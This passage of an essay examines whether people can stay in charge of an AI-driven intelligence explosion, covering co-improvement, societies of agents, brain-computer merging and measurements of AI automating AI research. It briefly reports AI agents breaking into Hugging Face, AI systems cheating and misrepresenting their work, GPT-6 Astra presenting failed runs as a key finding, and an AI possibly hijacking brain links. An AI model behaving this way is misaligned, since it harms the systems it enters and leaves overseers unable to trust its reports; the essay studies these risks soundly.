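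They think co-improvement would be faster than trying to build AI that improves itself without people. Past breakthroughs often combined a new method with new data. AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, depended on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures. Researchers found such combinations only after many dead ends. AI can't yet do all of this work unaided, and people and AI are good at different things, so together they should find the next breakthrough sooner.

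This argument was reasonable in December 2025, and the experiment Salvaggio described suggests that it still partly holds. But it works only while people's contributions outweigh the delays they cause. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI eventually to surpass people by a large margin on every measure, and from then on the desire for speed would be a reason to leave people out.

Weston and Foerster's safety argument could hold for longer, because people don't have to be faster than the machine to notice where its work is heading. People who take part in every step have more chances to redirect the work, whereas an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, such as "solving AI" without regard to what people need. Weston and Foerster also hope that an AI with superhuman theoretical skill could help people build systems they can prove are safe.

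But people can redirect research only if they understand it. Conitzer imagines asking your dog whether you should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can tell you whether it would rather have dinner or go to the park, but it can't help you choose a country. People might one day be in a similar position with a much more advanced AI, even one that sincerely wanted their opinion. Co-improvement is meant to delay this by making people more capable too, though Weston and Foerster don't estimate how much more capable people could become.

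#### Measuring success

Weston and Foerster propose new benchmarks for how well AI collaborates on research, along with training data and methods to raise the scores. They want to improve the quality of research, not the number of papers. They leave the details, which matter a great deal, to whoever builds the benchmarks. A team of people and AI could do far better than people alone even if the people contributed nothing, so a useful benchmark would also compare the team with the AI working alone. Because co-improvement is meant to improve people too, the benchmark should also test whether researchers become better at judging ideas and results, including without the AI's help.

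Teaching AI to collaborate with researchers may also teach it to work without them, because a model that has learned to choose good problems with a researcher has learned much of what it needs to choose them alone. Records of researchers correcting the model would be valuable training data for a company that wanted to automate their work. Weston and Foerster accept that success would probably produce a superintelligence able to improve itself, but they hope people will have guided it well by then.

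Yet they also want people to always be "a necessary, but maximally augmented" part of every kind of decision. This is hard to reconcile with machines that do everything better. If people's work is no longer needed, people can be necessary only because a rule or agreement requires their consent. Co-improvement might make them better at deciding whether to consent, but it wouldn't create that requirement.

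Clark (2025), in *Import AI 437*, calls co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects that its supporters may be "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist" because they are anxious about automated research. This is mostly a claim about the supporters' motives, but the competitive pressure to drop slow partners is a reason to doubt that the goal is achievable. Anthropic's own choices will help determine how likely that world is.

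### Intelligence as a society

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) give a different reason for expecting people to stay involved in their *Science* essay, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that intelligence is inherently social and that earlier leaps came from new ways of combining minds, not from better individual brains. They therefore reject the picture of a single machine that improves itself until it leaves everyone behind. Among primates, intelligence rose with the size of the social group. Language let people build on what earlier generations had learned, and writing and bureaucracy created institutions that could do more than their members understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without knowing how they affected the whole economy.

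Language models learn from the written record of all this and would continue the sequence. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from "centaurs", groups of people and AI. One person might direct many agents, one AI might serve many people, or the groups might keep changing.

They think the way AI models reason is a further sign that intelligence is social. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Kim, Lai and colleagues, including Evans and Agüera y Arcas, gave 8,262 problems to two models trained to reason at length and to several ordinary ones. Another AI model then classified the written reasoning. The reasoning models were much more likely to question themselves, change perspective and reconcile conflicting views, even when their answers were not longer than those of the ordinary models.

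Kim and colleagues also tested whether this conversational style improves reasoning. When they strengthened an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the model's accuracy on an arithmetic game rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent. In a separate experiment, a model began questioning itself during training that rewarded only correct answers and proper formatting.

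This is good evidence that back-and-forth reasoning helps, but weaker evidence that it helps because it is social. Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its work more, which would help a solitary thinker too. Randomly chosen conversational features improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than randomly chosen non-conversational ones.

Evans and colleagues conclude that AI needs institutions as well as good training. They compare the usual method of training AI on human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it could work for billions of AI agents. A court works because the judge, lawyers and jury have defined roles, whoever fills them. Governments could similarly use AI systems to check the systems used by companies and other branches of government. A labour department's AI, for example, might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination.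 People "remain in the loop" because they belong to these institutions alongside the agents.

### Whether the society needs people

If intelligence is social, a very capable AI system will probably be a society of some kind, but that society need not include people. Every earlier human institution needed human members because nothing else could do their jobs. Evans and colleagues describe how a society of AI agents could form. An agent facing a hard problem copies itself, gives the copies different tasks and combines their results, and a copy that gets stuck can start a smaller society of its own. No person has to take part, just as none took part in the debates that Kim and colleagues studied. The OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in also worked together.

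The comparison with a court may even weaken the case for keeping human members. If a role matters more than who fills it, an AI that fills it better can replace the person. The scribe is also an awkward example, because a person can belong to a very intelligent system without steering it or understanding what it is working toward.

A society of minds doesn't have to be slow or safe either. Good's argument also applies to a community of AI copies inside one company. Evans and colleagues worry that people who fear a single giant mind will make policies against a technology that may never exist, but limits on automated research would apply to such a community as much as to a single machine.

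A mixed society may also need people for other reasons. They might notice mistakes that agents trained in the same way all make, although a company could also get variety by using different models. They know things about what they want that a machine would have to guess. And they have interests of their own, which matters if checks and balances are meant to stop any one group from regulating itself. Evans and colleagues appeal to this last reason, which seems the best. But it is a reason for people to reserve certain roles for themselves, as the law reserves jury service for citizens, and doesn't show that the society would work less well without them.

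Evans and colleagues expect most minds in the next explosion to be non-biological, with eight billion people and eventually trillions of agents. Even one trillion would mean 125 agents for every person. Such a small minority could still steer, as the ten staff did in the hypothetical laboratory where they chose the projects, but only if they held the right positions. Evans and colleagues don't say which positions people should keep.

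## Joining the brain to the machine

Licklider and Engelbart wanted to improve the tools and methods around the brain, so the human-machine partnerships they proposed can last only while an ordinary brain can follow what the machine is doing. Supporters of merging with machines want to change the brain itself or attach something to it. If machine parts carried out some of a person's own thinking, a company in a hurry would have no separate, slower human to leave out.

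### Vinge's easier road

*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Biologists might also improve the brain directly. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, called the arrival of such intelligence the Singularity and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

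Most people who discussed the subject had the first way in mind. Vinge thought intelligence amplification was very likely "a much easier road". He argued that the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, so building on humans should be easier than finding out what people are and then making machines with all the same qualities.

Much of what he proposed needs no implants. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, and decision-support programs to take guidance from their users as well as advise them. But he also considered direct links to the brain. He thought even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. Adding a fast new channel to the brain's existing ones would be far harder. For that he suggested experiments on animal embryos, so that the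 brain could develop with the electrodes already in place.

So far, building AI has been easier than joining brains to machines. AI agents write most of the code at the leading companies, while the best-known brain implant lets paralysed people control a computer. Vinge was right that starting with a working brain is an advantage, but engineers can copy, retrain and take apart an AI model in ways they can't with a brain.

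### Keeping up with the machines

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045, according to Fortune (2026). He kept these dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he also predicted that during the 2030s microscopic robots will connect the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles language and abstract thought, to artificial neurons in the cloud. Human ancestors evolved more neocortex and eventually gained language and art. Kurzweil thinks a further extension, which wouldn't have to fit inside a skull, could bring abilities that are just as new.

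In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a startup that hopes to get nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them from a cap. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that Kurzweil thinks phones and other external devices slow people's access to AI. He wants to merge the smartphone with the brain.

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, also thinks the problem is the connection. He considers people with phones to be cyborgs of a kind already, but they have to type their thoughts with their thumbs. At a summit in Dubai in 2017 he put this output at about 10 bits per second, compared with a trillion for a computer. He hopes a faster link will allow a symbiosis between people and AI, which he presents as protection against an AI that might wipe out humanity. In 2020 he gave Neuralink's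 mission as "If you can't beat em, join em", according to Stanford University's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse*.

But slow output doesn't seem to be what would stop people from driving an intelligence explosion, since one typed sentence can already set a team of AI agents to work. The staff who signed forty summaries in the hypothetical laboratory could have typed a refusal in a second, but they had no way of knowing whether to refuse. Paradromics, another company that makes brain interfaces, accepts that human thought and behaviour produce only 10 to 50 bits per second, but wants high-resolution links for other reasons, including the richness of the senses and full control of a body. Musk's plan would keep people in charge only if the link improved their understanding as well as the speed at which they can give orders.

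### One team instead of two species

Altman gave a different reason in *The Merge* in 2017, when he was already working on OpenAI. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so people should want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". In the alternative he described, people would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer's main software, and then fade away.

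Altman used "merge" loosely, to mean anything from electrodes in the brain to a very close friendship with a chatbot. He believed the merge had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. These examples are awkward for anyone who hopes a merge will keep people in charge, since in both the machine controls the person.

Hudson (2017) objected that Altman's hope "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". This is a serious problem for the argument about conflict. Machines that care about people are unlikely to fight them, whether or not the two merge, and it's hard to see how an electrode would make an indifferent machine care. Altman could answer that merged people would be part of the dominant species and wouldn't need its goodwill, but that would be true only if they had real influence within the merged system.

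By 2025 Altman had changed the order of events. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he wanted developers to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He still expected a slow merge, in which some people would "plug in" while many others lived much as before. If alignment comes first, people no longer need to merge to survive, but they might still want to, because even perfectly aligned machines could leave them as passive beneficiaries.

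Altman is also a co-founder, in a personal capacity, of Merge Labs, which announced $252 million in funding from OpenAI and others in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), the company's long-term mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Another co-founder, Alex Blania, said in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that a device that did this was as important as human-level AI, because it would help people to imagine, create and understand more. The company is exploring ultrasound, combined with proteins that make neurons' activity easier to detect. It plans to start with patients and eventually reach as many people as possible. This aim is more modest than Altman's in 2017, because people could get more out of AI, as Blania hopes, without having any say in how it develops.

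### The argument they share

Some supporters turn to merging because they have given up on the other options. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, the entrepreneur Trent McConaghy argues that a slowdown would fail if even one participant refused to comply. He also rejects the view that people should accept AI as the next stage of evolution, because he wants humanity to keep an active role. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly argues that limits on AI would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion, so people will probably accept the risks of AI and then need "the accelerated fusion of man and machine" to keep their grasp on the world.

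These writers differ in their reasons and methods, but the case for merging as a way to stay in charge comes down to four premises:

1. Machines will surpass unaided people at nearly all intellectual work, including the design of better machines.
2. A person who is joined to such a machine gains its abilities.
3. The joined person is still the one who wants things and makes the decisions.
4. People can join with machines in time, before unaided people have lost their influence.

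If all four are true, people could drive even a very fast intelligence explosion, because some of the most capable minds in it would be theirs.

Each premise needs its own evidence. The section on what people still contribute once machines are strong tests premise 1. Premise 2 depends partly on how waiting for people affects the feedback loop, since a person joined to a machine who still thought at the speed of a brain could slow the machine down. The section on whether brains can be linked or improved fast enough tests premise 4 and the rest of premise 2. The section on whether a merged mind would still be a human driver tests premise 3.

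Premises 2 and 3 are in tension. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine story by Vance, describes how electrodes in the part of his brain that controls movement let him move a cursor by thought. Arbaugh clearly still makes his own decisions, because when he plays chess with the cursor, he chooses the moves with the same brain as before. The implant restores a very valuable ability, but it doesn't make him better at chess. A device that did would have to help choose the moves, and then it would be less clear that the decisions were his.

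Altman's critics focus on premise 3. The Nation (2026) contrasts his May 2026 promise of tools to "augment and elevate people" with his 2017 prediction that humanity would design its own descendants. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even the outcome Altman considers good would end the human species.

### Four ways to do it

Proposals for enhancing people differ in what they add and in where decisions then happen. Only some involve merging the brain with a machine in the strict sense.

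| Method | What it adds | Where decisions happen |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | A channel between the brain and an outside computer | In the brain, with software interpreting its signals |
| Gradual replacement | Artificial parts that take over the work of brain tissue, piece by piece | In brain and machine together, and finally in the machine |
| Whole brain emulation | A detailed copy of a particular brain's processing, running on a computer | In the computer; the original brain, if it survives, decides separately |
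| Biological enhancement | A more capable brain, through genetics or other biological methods | In the brain |

Companies are developing brain-computer interfaces. These leave decisions in the brain only as long as the software reads them correctly, and OpenAI expects AI to "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) imagines using such an interface at work in 2027. A researcher wearing a headband looks at a chart and feels confused by the labels. The software turns this vague reaction into an instruction, and an AI agent changes the labels. While making coffee, the researcher briefly thinks about the next day's lunch with a job candidate. The agent decides an updated chart would be useful for the conversation and starts on it.

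Bashkansky describes this kind of AI as a "natural, joyful extension of you". It probably would be for a task like labeling a chart, but if a researcher were deciding which model to train next, it would matter a great deal whether they had made a choice or the software had treated a passing thought as one.

An interface can also become more like a replacement for the brain. Kurzweil expects the artificial part of the mind to eventually have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. The brain might still set the direction, as ten people did among ten thousand agents in the hypothetical laboratory, but only if it could tell what the artificial part was doing.

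Emulation would remove the wait for a biological brain. Vinge imagined a mind that ran a million times faster than its masters, and at that speed an emulated researcher would do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds. But Vinge called speed alone "weak superhumanity", and doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years. So a fast copy of a person could keep pace with a machine and still not understand it.

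### Enhancing people first

Some people support biological enhancement but reject merging with machines. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a ban on superintelligence and want scientists to use the time it gains to make people more intelligent. Those people could then work out how to build a superintelligence safely, or decide not to build one.

They put people first because alignment may not allow trial and error. Engineers usually learn from failures, but a misaligned superintelligence might leave no one alive to learn. Somebody would have to recognise a flawed plan before trying it, and Yudkowsky doesn't trust today's researchers to do that. He hopes that sufficiently enhanced people would know when their own ideas weren't going to work.

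This proposal doesn't need premise 4 in its original form, because people would no longer be racing the machines. It also makes premise 3 much easier to accept, because decisions would stay in a human brain with no software attached. But it needs a ban that lasts as long as enhancement takes. If the only effective methods worked before birth, the first enhanced researchers would need about 25 years to grow up and train, while the delay in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would last only ten.

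Vinge would have expected the ban to fail, because he thought every advance in automation brought such a competitive advantage that forbidding it would only ensure that somebody else developed it first. The enhancement itself is also dangerous, because people who were better at aligning AI would presumably be better at building it too, and a government or company might recruit them for a secret project. So the ban would become more important as people became more intelligent. Even so, this is the only one of these proposals that tries to improve people's judgment before they have to rely on it.

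### Brain surgery as a survival plan

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell objects that if people need brain surgery just to survive a threat from their own technology, they have perhaps already made a mistake.

Russell thinks developers should make machines safe for people as they are, instead of altering people to fit the machines. His objection would apply equally to a compulsory device that didn't require surgery. Subsense wants to avoid surgery by using a nasal spray, and Merge Labs hopes its device might one day sit outside the head.

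McConaghy's reply is better. McConaghy argues that even if starting the race was a mistake, no one can call it off, and people have to deal with the situation they are in. The strength of this reply depends on whether the race can be stopped. McConaghy compares AI with nuclear weapons, which still exist after decades of disarmament talks. But those talks did produce limits and inspections, and a country that could get similar ones for AI would have little reason to prefer altering its citizens' brains.

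Russell's remark is most persuasive on behalf of people who would refuse to merge. Altman expects many people not to plug in, and Vinge also thought some might remain unaltered. The best Vinge could hope for them was kind treatment, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". They would have no more control than the laboratory staff whose signatures changed nothing, so merging could keep people as drivers only by separating those who joined from everyone else.

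### Who would be joined

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be clearly safer than AI, but concluded that he couldn't say it was. He warned that enhancing individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". He also thought a being designed from scratch might turn out kinder than one "based on fang and talon", because millions of years of evolution have taught people to treat competition as deadly.

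This counts against the common assumption that a superhuman mind is safer if it started out as a person. The assumption has some support, since human motives are familiar and societies have long experience of restraining powerful people. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also show that a mind without aggressive instincts can cause trouble. But societies restrain powerful people largely by outnumbering and outwitting them, and they would be unable to outwit a small enhanced elite.

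If everyone had access, there would be no such elite. E184's *A Path to BCI for All* argues that implants can't give everyone access. The company, which wants to build a brain interface that needs no surgery, notes that Americans have roughly 1.5 million plastic surgeries and a little over half a million laser eye operations a year. Even at two million brain implants a year, reaching eight billion people would take 4,000 years. Operations in other countries would shorten that time, but healthy people are also much less likely to volunteer for brain surgery than for plastic surgery.

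E184 hopes that brain interfaces will spread as mobile phones did, from toys for the wealthy to tools for some of the world's poorest people. Phones took about fifty years to do this, and the company expects interfaces to spread faster. But a slow spread would matter more for an interface that made people more intelligent than for a communication device, because its first users could use their advantage to extend it. In an intelligence explosion, a lead of even two or three years might be permanent. E184 also doesn't have the technology yet, and it judges that no existing method of reading the brain without surgery is good enough for what it wants to do.

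### Who else could reach the brain

Altman's essays give reasons to worry about outside influence. In 2017 he admitted he had a very hard time resisting what algorithms pushed him to do. In 2025 he wrote that social media feeds exploit something in the brain that overrides people's long-term preferences. Those feeds reach people through a screen, which they can put down, but Subsense wants its nanoparticles to stimulate neurons as well as read them. Researchers are also studying how ultrasound could change brain activity.

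An intruder who took over such a device might be able to alter what its owner felt or wanted. The Hugging Face break-in makes it plausible that the intruder could be an AI. But the company that runs the device could have just as much influence without breaking in. If most of a person's reasoning took place on rented computers, as in Kurzweil's vision, the provider could monitor it, change it in an update or cut it off when a payment failed, and a government could order the provider to do any of these.

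The simplest protection is a device that can't write to the brain, so that it could reveal private thoughts but not plant them. At a press dinner in August 2025, Altman said he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, and added, "Maybe I want read-only". Buntz (2025), in *Altman’s rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams*, connects the remark with Merge Labs' interest in ultrasound. E184's first product would also work in only one direction. The machine's answers would still have to come back through the eyes and ears, so the user would gain a faster way to give orders but very little new understanding. The links that could do most for premise 2 are those that write to the brain, which also expose it most.

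Engineers could add safeguards to a two-way link, such as doing the processing on hardware the user owns or letting independent experts inspect the software. These would help against ordinary criminals and greedy companies, but less against an AI that could hide things better than the experts could find them. A physical switch could cut the connection without anyone having to understand the software. But someone who did most of their thinking through the link would lose most of their abilities by disconnecting, and an attacker who controlled the link could persuade them that they had no reason to.

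## What people still contribute once machines are strong

People can be worse than a machine at a job and still improve the result, just as a proofreader who couldn't have written a novel can catch the novelist's mistakes. So people could contribute even if machines surpass unaided people at nearly all intellectual work, as the case for merging assumes. Much of the evidence from AI laboratories doesn't show whether people add anything in this way, because it lacks a comparison between mixed teams of people and machines and the machines alone.

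Whether humans can remain drivers of the intelligence explosion may also depend on what they contribute. One contribution is labour, such as writing code and running experiments. Another is judgement, the skill of choosing which problems, experiments and results deserve attention, which AI researchers often call research taste. Somebody also has to decide what the research should achieve and for whom. Machines could take over the labour long before they take over the judgement or the choice of aims.

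### The work AI already does

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before Anthropic first released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer now merges eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic warns that that figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code, not their quality.

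An engineer can let Claude write every line of code and still do much of the thinking, by planning the change in detail and correcting Claude along the way. The share of research and development that Claude leads is therefore a better measure of its independence than the share of code it writes. That share had risen to 26 percent by August 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, and people were still more closely involved in the rest of the work.

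Claude does best when somebody has set the goal in advance. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs won't speed up nearly as much.

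Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude graded the sessions, counting one as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation, and it found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours, when this would normally take two or three days.

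In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The Chinese news article *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (机器之心, 2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research division worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Until June, they had worked fewer hours than people. The median researcher used about $600 worth of AI output a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

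Hours and dollars measure effort, though, and three agents repeating the same failed experiment still count as three. OpenAI's November figures are more informative about results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without human help completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. OpenAI calls this uneven pattern a "jagged frontier".

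AI agents' abilities are uneven, so anyone who delegates work to them has to know which tasks they can do and notice when they only appear to have done them. Chan and colleagues say that AI systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat and misrepresent their work. OpenAI's GPT-6 also fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. So people still do some of the labour, but their work increasingly consists of assigning tasks and checking results, which takes judgement.

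### Research taste

Anthropic says people have the advantage in research taste "for now". This taste includes picking good problems, knowing which findings to believe, and recognising when to give up on a method.

Anthropic measured part of this using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, 64 percent.

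Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher could have done better, so these figures don't show that Claude has better taste than the researchers. When Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. At face value, a model that wins 64 percent of the time when the researcher's move is weak and 20 percent when it is strong would beat the researcher overall only if more than about two thirds of the researcher's moves were weak, and nobody has reported the real proportion.

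A team could do better than either partner alone by following the model at the researcher's weak moments and the researcher at the strong ones. But someone would have to tell these moments apart as they happened, and Anthropic could do so only because it knew how the sessions ended. This would be hard for the researcher, who presumably thinks a detour is a good idea when starting it.

In Anthropic's project on weak supervisors, agents came up with the hypotheses and designed every experiment by themselves. They scored 97 percent, while two human researchers scored 23 percent. Anthropic says that people's only meaningful role was to set the direction by choosing the problem and the scoring method.

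The agents in the experiment that Salvaggio described did much worse when they had to evaluate their own studies, probably because they had no score to improve. A score shows an agent when an approach isn't working, so the person who wrote the scoring rubric had already supplied much of the judgement. In most research, nobody can write a rubric like that, because the researchers don't yet know what a good answer looks like.

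Some results suggest that AI can judge ideas without a score. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were better than experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would succeed. They also describe an automated system that came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. This is a modest achievement, because workshops accept less polished work than the main conferences.

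### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

None of these measurements directly shows whether AI is making models improve faster, which is the most important question for an intelligence explosion. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team examined benchmark results for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 people, but didn't try the unreleased models themselves.

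The main public estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. In METR's comparison, the score rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fit the data about equally well. Lorica reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which could make the later improvement look larger than it was. Most of the METR team still thought about two was the most likely figure, but they would not have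 been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in pace. The newer unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. Epoch hadn't detected a speed-up in August, perhaps partly because its tests used public models.

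METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It estimates that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration in October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

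Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted even METR's reasons for the 80 percent estimate. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. METR accepts no payment for its work and kept control of its conclusions, which is some reason to trust it. But it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

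Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to appear fast. But Chan and Huamani (2026) report, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR thought the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

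#### Feeling faster and being faster

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By October, the average answer in informal emoji polls was about twelve times for the best internal model.

There are good reasons to distrust such answers. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey that Anthropic had used as evidence about risk for having too few respondents and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". An earlier METR experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. AI made them 19 percent slower, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20 percent faster.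 Today's tools are much better, but people may still be bad at judging how much time AI saves them.

Even so, twelve might not be far off. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than a doubling of labour. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment. The argument goes like this:

1. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training compute. If each had been contributing one unit of progress a year and compute still contributes one, then doubling the total to four units requires three from algorithms. Cotra uses a range of two to three times the old rate, to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.
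2. Better algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power doesn't grow any faster, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up. That means four to nine times as much.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Having ten times as many researchers would help much less, because they would get in each other's way. The estimate is very uncertain, and squaring it increases the uncertainty. If the true speed-up in algorithms were 1.4, labour would only need to double.

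The estimate also can't be used to predict what would happen without the researchers. It treats AI as something that multiplies human labour, so with no human labour the output is zero by assumption. METR's interviews suggest that this assumption is roughly right for now. METR understands that AI can't yet make very significant contributions, entirely by itself, to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that this could soon change.

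### Epoch's attempts to automate itself

METR's estimate applies mainly to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Epoch AI tested models on less tidy tasks that its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. It graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in the October 2026 round, with an average score of 65 percent. This doesn't mean they could do 65 percent of the work, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results if an employee had submitted it. The points the models earned may also have been the easy ones. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them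 into runnable experiments.

Somebody has to check the work that models do, as a mistake by GPT-6 Astra shows. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, so 22 percent of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone who read only the write-up would have been misled about the models' abilities. A researcher who knew how such experiments go wrong would have checked the limit first.

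The November round included newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met Epoch's employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and miss the most important findings. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

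The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's next-step test, which Claude judged. But Claude sided with the researcher in about 80 percent of the strong moments, so any such bias can't have been overwhelming.

Epoch's results are compatible with METR's. Both groups found AI strongest on tasks that someone has defined clearly, and help with those tasks alone could speed up a laboratory a great deal. Epoch may also underestimate what agents can do inside the leading companies, which have unreleased models and can use far more computing power on each task. The gap is also closing on some tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work.

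Epoch didn't test how well its staff do with AI compared with AI alone. An employee who has to find and fix the errors in an answer that scores 65 percent clearly adds something. If a future model scores 99 percent, an employee's corrections could easily make its answers worse, a problem chess players have long had with chess engines.

### Centaur chess

Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The following year, in León, Spain, he and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer during the games. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov was most clearly superior at calculating tactics, and he later wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that the machine had cancelled out this advantage.

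In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with powerful machines, but two American amateurs using three ordinary computers at once won. Kasparov credited their skill at guiding the programs, including getting them to examine the right positions in depth. He argued that this skill mattered more than either chess talent or computing power.

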